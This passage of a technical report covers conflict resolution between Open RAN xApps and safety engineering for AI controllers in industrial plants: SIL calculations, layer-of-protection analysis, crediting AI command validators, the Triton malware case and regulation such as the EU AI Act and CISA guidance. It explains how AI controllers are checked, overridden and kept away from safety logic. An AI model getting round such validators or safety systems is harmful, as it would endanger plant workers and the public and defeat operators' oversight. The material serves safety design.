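The check helped most when the energy weight w was small and the twin was badly wrong. With w = 0.1 and the largest twin error, total throughput was about 64 megabits per second with the check and 53 without it. With an exact twin, the unchecked method was already optimal. The check made little difference with w = 1, because large twin errors happened to push the unchecked method towards low power, which was close to the best setting.

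QACM and the plain energy-saving request met more targets because the power target was low (19 dBm). The new method maximises utility without using the targets, so an operator with binding targets would have reason to prefer QACM.

The test also favoured the error check. The twin was exact for the first ten steps, which let the controller find and store a very good setting. The simulated network then stayed the same, so that setting remained good. In a real network, the best setting changes with traffic, but the controller has no rule for discarding an old record. The researchers also chose the error threshold of 1 because it gave the lowest regret in the same runs they used to evaluate the method.

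### Deciding whether to intervene

Some conflicts do no harm, or end before the controller can act. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) therefore adds a step to decide whether to intervene. This step predicts the weakest phone signal in the cell by adding the requested power changes to the current signal strength. It allows for an error of 3.36 dB in either direction, a margin that covered 95% of the prediction errors in separate calibration runs.

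Suppose the signal must stay at or above −95 dBm. The coverage xApp requests 1 dB more power and the energy-saving xApp requests 1 dB less, so the predicted signal is the same as the current one.

- At −90 dBm, even the pessimistic estimate of −93.36 meets the limit, and the controller allows both commands.
- At −102 dBm, even the optimistic estimate of −98.64 misses the limit. The controller allows the increase and reduces or blocks the cut.
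- At −95 dBm, the result is uncertain. The controller allows the increase, withholds the cut and waits for the next measurement, for at most two control cycles of half a second each. If the result is still uncertain, it intervenes.

When the controller intervenes, it allows as much of the power cut as the pessimistic estimate permits. If the signal is still uncertain at −92.5 dBm after the maximum wait, the controller grants the energy-saving xApp 0.14 dB of the 1 dB reduction it requested.

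Wadud and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones, in which each decision affected the conditions for later ones. They averaged results over 20 runs and compared the method with a fixed priority for coverage and with no conflict resolution. They did not compare it with QACM or a digital twin.

| Method | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Signal below limit |
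|---|---|---|---|
| No resolution | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Triage gave the best result on all three measures, but the signal was still below the limit at most decisions, and triage used only 0.7% less energy than fixed priority. The paper attributes the gains to the way triage handles each intervention, but this does not explain why triage protected the signal better than a rule that blocked every conflicting power cut.

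The paper's claim of 30% fewer interventions depends on what counts as an intervention. In one run, fixed priority overruled the energy-saving xApp in all 400 conflicts. Triage intervened in 280, waited in 101 and allowed both commands in 19. But waiting also temporarily blocks the power cut, and if it counts as an intervention, the reduction is only 4.75%.

The statistical guarantee applies only when the controller allows both conflicting commands. The signal then has at most a 5% chance of falling below the limit, provided that future prediction errors resemble those in the calibration runs. No such failure occurred, but the controller allowed both commands in only about 5% of conflicts, so the guarantee does not cover the other 95%. In 30 interventions, even blocking every power cut could not bring the signal up to the limit.

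Less accurate predictions require a wider margin, which leaves more cases uncertain. In a separate test, the share of conflicts with a clear result fell from 88.5% at a margin of 3.36 dB to 14% at 12 dB.

### Repeated resolution and oscillation

Resolving one conflict can cause another. In one of QACM's test cases, the value that satisfied two xApps pushed a third below its target. The controller then recalculated with all three and chose the same value, so the third xApp stayed below its target. In another case, adding a fourth xApp moved the chosen value from 5 to 22.

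Including the xApps from the earlier conflict makes the controller less likely to alternate between two solutions. If it considered only the xApps in the latest conflict, it could satisfy one group and then the other indefinitely. Wadud and colleagues do not prove that repeated calculations settle on one value, and changes in traffic can start the process again.

The twin-based method can oscillate for a different reason. The controller measures the twin's error only at the setting in use. Suppose the error is 3 at the setting the twin prefers and 0.5 at the stored setting. After the controller switches to the stored setting, the average error drops below 1 within a few steps, and the controller returns to the twin's choice. The error then rises and the controller switches back, so it would try the twin's poor choice every third or fourth step. Almohammedi and colleagues present the automatic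 return as an advantage, which it is if the twin has really become accurate again.

A minimum time between changes would limit how often the power could switch, much as the water tank's valve must hold each setting for three seconds. But the controller would then react more slowly when coverage suddenly worsened.

### Evidence from live networks

The results for compromise values, twin monitoring and triage come from calculations or simulations. The QACM simulation did not include a near-real-time controller, and its xApps were simple functions. Wadud and colleagues write that QACM still needs better performance predictions and tests in real deployments. The strongest practical evidence is for fixed priority, but it comes from one small laboratory network.

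Calculation time may be another obstacle in live networks. QACM needs a prediction from every xApp involved for each candidate value, and Wadud and colleagues warn that resolving a conflict among many xApps could take longer than the controller has available.

Almohammedi and colleagues also describe a demonstration with equipment from several vendors, in which an energy-saving rApp ran alongside an xApp that directs traffic between cells. The demonstration showed that the two apps need careful coordination to avoid worsening service for users. The O-RAN Alliance has published a specification for detecting, resolving and avoiding conflicts, which could make it easier for operators to use such methods with xApps from different vendors.

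## Independent safety systems and the rules for AI in industrial control

If a command validator lets an unsafe command through, a hazardous plant should still have equipment that can stop the process. A *safety instrumented system* has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It responds to the state of the plant rather than to commands, so it works the same way whether a neural network, an operator or a burst pipe caused the problem. The protective functions in the simulated chemical plant imitate such a system but have no safety rating, whereas the local check in Google's cooling plants screens commands.

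Two international standards set out how to build these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies to the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants. Regulators and contracts often refer to them, though neither is a law.

### Probability of failure on demand

A safety instrumented system carries out one or more *safety functions*, each of which protects against a particular hazard, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A *demand* is an occasion when the plant needs the function, and the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the function then fails. The standards divide this probability into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), which the risk engineer Olivier Iddir describes as order-of-magnitude bands of risk reduction.

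| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The dangerous failures are the hidden ones. A valve that has seized in the open position causes no trouble until the plant needs it to close. If such failures occur at a rate λ per hour and engineers test the equipment every T hours, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

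PFD ≈ λ · T / 2

because a failure goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists failure rates for the parts of a pressure-protection function. With a single chain of these parts and a perfect test once a year (8,760 hours), the formula gives the following results.

| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | Average PFD |
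|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.50 | 0.0022 |
| Logic solver | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Valve and solenoid | 2.10 | 0.0092 |
| Whole function | 2.62 | 0.0115 |

The function just misses SIL 2. Testing it every six months would halve its failure probability to 0.0057, which would meet SIL 2. The valve accounts for 80% of the failure probability and the logic for less than 1%, partly because the logic only compares a pressure with a limit. In an AI validator, the weakest part is probably the model that predicts a command's effect.

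A safety function can also shut the plant down unnecessarily, which resembles a false block. The same list gives rates for failures towards the safe side. If every such failure caused a shutdown, the function would stop a healthy plant about once every 15 years.

ABB's *SIL Methodology*, a brochure from an industrial equipment supplier, explains that engineers must consider a system's architecture and *systematic capability*, as well as its failure probability, when they determine its safety integrity level. Systematic capability concerns errors in design, software or procedures, which recur whenever the same conditions arise. Frequent testing finds a seized valve, but it does not find systematic errors such as a limit that someone set too high.

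### Multiplying the layers

IEC's *EN 61511-3:2017* illustrates methods for deciding which safety integrity level a safety function needs. One common method, *layer-of-protection analysis*, multiplies how often a dangerous situation arises by the failure probability of each layer that could stop it.

Suppose a controller's error threatens to overpressurise a vessel once in ten years. An independent layer fails to stop the error one time in ten, and the safety function fails one time in a hundred:

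0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years, compared with about once in 1,000 years without the independent layer. The company compares the estimated frequency with the risk it will tolerate and adds or improves layers if the frequency is too high.

Now suppose the independent layer is a command validator that reads the same pressure transmitter as the safety function. If the transmitter reads too low, the validator accepts the unsafe command and the safety function does not react to the rising pressure. The two failures are no longer independent, so multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 gives the wrong answer.

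In the example above, the transmitter caused about a fifth of the safety function's failures, which here means a probability of 0.002. The remaining causes still multiply:

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0982 × 0.0080 ≈ 0.0028

The numbers 0.0982 and 0.0080 are the chances that the validator and the safety function, respectively, fail for reasons other than the shared transmitter. The vessel is now expected to burst 0.00028 times a year, almost three times the rate in the first calculation, although neither layer is less reliable by itself. If every failure of the safety function came from the shared transmitter, the validator would add no protection.

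Layers can share computers and engineering records as well as sensors. A validator that runs on the same computer as the controller may fail with it, so the fault that creates the need for protection also disables the protection. The guidance to IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), illustrates independence between a control-system function and the initiating cause. Two layers may also rely on the same engineering records, as the validator and the separate meters did in Xia's tests.

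How often demands occur matters as much as the layers. A controller that issues a command every five minutes issues about 105,000 a year. If one in 10,000 of these is dangerous, the validator faces 10 or 11 demands a year and lets about one through. If the safety function then fails one time in a hundred, there is about one accident per century, a hundred times the rate in the original calculation.

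### A statistical claim and a logical one

A safety integrity level is based on the probability that a safety function fails, whereas a shield's proof is a guarantee that holds under certain conditions. Designers use failure data to estimate how often the safety function with a PFD of 0.01 will fail. The shield for the water tank always keeps the level within its limits if its model and measurements are correct, but the proof doesn't include the probability that they are.

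An analyst who includes a shield in the layer calculation has to supply that probability. If the model is wrong in a way that matters on one demand in twenty, the shield can fail on one demand in twenty, even if its proof is sound. Sensor errors, computer faults and commands that bypass the shield add to this. The proof is still useful because it rules out wrong decisions by the shield where the model holds, so the analyst has fewer causes of failure to estimate.

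### Crediting an AI validator as a protection layer

A company would need evidence that a validator fails on at most one demand in ten before crediting it with a tenfold reduction in risk. Under IEC 61511, a tenfold reduction is also the most a company can claim for ordinary control equipment that does not meet the safety standards. The validator would need to be independent of the controller, the event that creates the demand, and every other layer in the calculation. Someone would have to specify which hazard the validator protects against and test it regularly.

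Testing could establish a limit on a validator's failure probability. If a validator handles 29 independent demands without a failure, its failure probability is below 0.1 with 95% confidence, because a validator with a failure probability of 0.1 or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing that the probability is below 0.01 at the same confidence takes 299 demands. Running that many tests is manageable in simulation, but the test demands have to resemble the real ones in kind and frequency, and the simulator must not share the validator's errors.

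Rafy's grid validator shows that a validator can easily lose credit for risk reduction. A 5% error in the line ratings raised its false acceptance rate to slightly above one in ten. With a 20% error, it would reduce the risk by a factor of only about three.

Updates also make it harder to claim credit for a validator, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The neural networks that checked commands in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants were retrained every day. To claim credit for such a validator, a company would have to freeze the networks, repeat the tests after each update, or show that updates cannot make the validator worse. It is easier to claim credit for a validator with fixed rules and a conventional simulation, although the simulation also needs updating when the plant changes.

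Until a company has such evidence, it can still install a validator and leave it out of the calculation. The validator may then reduce the number of demands on the safety system, but the plant has to meet its risk target without it.

### The Triton incident

In 2017, malware later named Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some controllers entered their safe state and shut down the process, which led the owner to investigate. The security company FireEye, which reported the attack that December, judged that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

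A layer calculation treats failures as random. An intruder who can reach both the controller and the safety system can disable the protection first and then cause the dangerous condition it was meant to stop, so a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 no longer describes the risk. Separate sensors and valves are not enough if the same network connection or maintenance account gives access to both layers.

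A safety system's independence has to cover access as well as equipment. An AI agent and its validator should have no means of changing the safety system's logic or limits, and the plant should restrict and record changes by people too. If the agent needs data from the safety system, read-only access is enough.

### ISO/IEC work on functional safety and AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The IEC 61508 standard was written with conventional software in mind, and newer documents address how it relates to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

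Most validators discussed so far fall into the second situation if a company uses them for safety. A precomputed shield or a power-flow check, for example, is conventional software that limits an AI controller. The cooling plants' filter relied on ten neural networks, so using it for safety would put AI inside the safety function. That requires evidence about the networks themselves, including how they behave on data unlike their training data.

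TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements. The certification company Nemko describes it as a foundation for a planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The British standards body BSI says the new series also covers conventional safety functions around AI systems and considers how security threats can affect safety. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which will contain application examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

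### What cybersecurity agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint advice for operators of infrastructure in which computers control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC).

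The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They say that predictive machine-learning models are typically used at the operational levels of a plant, and language models in business systems, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

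The guidance defines safety but not "safety decision". A language model that judges whether to release another model's command, like the judge in the chemical-plant experiment, seems to make one. If a language model only proposes a set point and conventional software decides whether to release it, an operator could argue that the software makes the safety decision. That argument is weaker if the plant depends on the model to propose a remedy in time.

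CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI acts directly on a process, a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. If AI changes control logic, the operator should define when a person must intervene, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading. People remain responsible for functional safety in every case.

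The agencies also warn that people can be poor supervisors of AI, because staff who rely on it may lose the skills to run the plant by hand and false alarms distract them. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the number of false positives with how often real problems occur. Suppose one command in 10,000 is unsafe and a validator refuses 1% of the safe ones. A person who reviews every refusal would see about 100 safe commands for each unsafe one, and might start approving them without looking closely.

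The guidance recommends fallback mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. Operators should update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. They should also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in, which is relevant to the access problem Triton exposed.

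The guidance comes closest to describing a command validator where it says that error-checking can keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds and advises establishing safe operating bounds for equipment. It does not specify a model, a safe set or an acceptable rate of false acceptance. All of its recommendations are voluntary.

### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties for *high-risk* AI systems. According to the European Commission, these include systems intended as *safety components* in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

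These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were delayed. The new date is 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. A system on the market or in service before the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

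The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. As reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

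Under these rules, a controller that saves energy in an office building's cooling plant would probably not be a safety component. A learned validator for a power grid probably would be, because its purpose is to stop dangerous commands. A validator with hand-written rules might fall outside the Act altogether. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs, and comparing a command with a fixed limit arguably doesn't involve inference.

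The hardest case to classify is a learned grid controller whose stated purpose is to cut costs but which could black out a hospital by mistake. The exception for optimisation may mean that it is not a safety component, but the rule on dangerous failures suggests that it is. An effective validator or safety system might support the argument that the controller's failure would not endanger anyone, but the amended definition does not specify how much weight to give such protection.

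The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) interprets critical infrastructure narrowly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to count as high-risk, which excludes systems that only inform, optimise or provide cybersecurity. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The draft dates from May 2026, before the new definition became law. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

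The Omnibus moved industrial machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the separate machinery regulation.

### Guidance for the electricity sector

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, first published guidance on AI in May 2025. The second edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), cites an independent review of AI in electricity networks that found a need for clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight as companies deploy more AI. Ofgem describes the guidance as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it.

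Ofgem also discusses proposed uses of AI with companies in its AI Reg Lab. In Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025), participants stressed human oversight, audit trails and "kill-switches". A kill-switch, like refusing every command, does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) recommends "human-led, AI-assisted" decisions and reminds participants that they remain responsible for complying with existing rules and laws.

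### Whether any rule requires a run-time validator

| Document | Status | Closest provision to a command validator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | binding, from December 2027 for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | risk control, human oversight and resilience to errors |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | standards, binding only through law or contract | independent safety functions where the risk calls for them |
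| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | information | conventional safety functions around AI |
| CISA and partners' guidance | voluntary | error-checking, safe bounds and fallback to non-AI control |
| Ofgem's guidance | good practice | proportionate assurance and oversight |

Of these documents, only the AI Act by itself creates legal duties for AI, and it does not require a component that checks each command. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks, including by adopting control measures for those they cannot eliminate. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and bring it to a stop in a safe state. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve it.

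A validator could help a provider meet all three requirements, but so could a narrower operating range, a conventional backup controller or human approval of each command. The duty to stop in a safe state may be the hardest to meet during an emergency at a grid or chemical plant, because switching off the AI is not enough. Technical standards still in preparation may give more detail on how to meet these duties, and following them could lead providers to install validators even though the Act does not require them.
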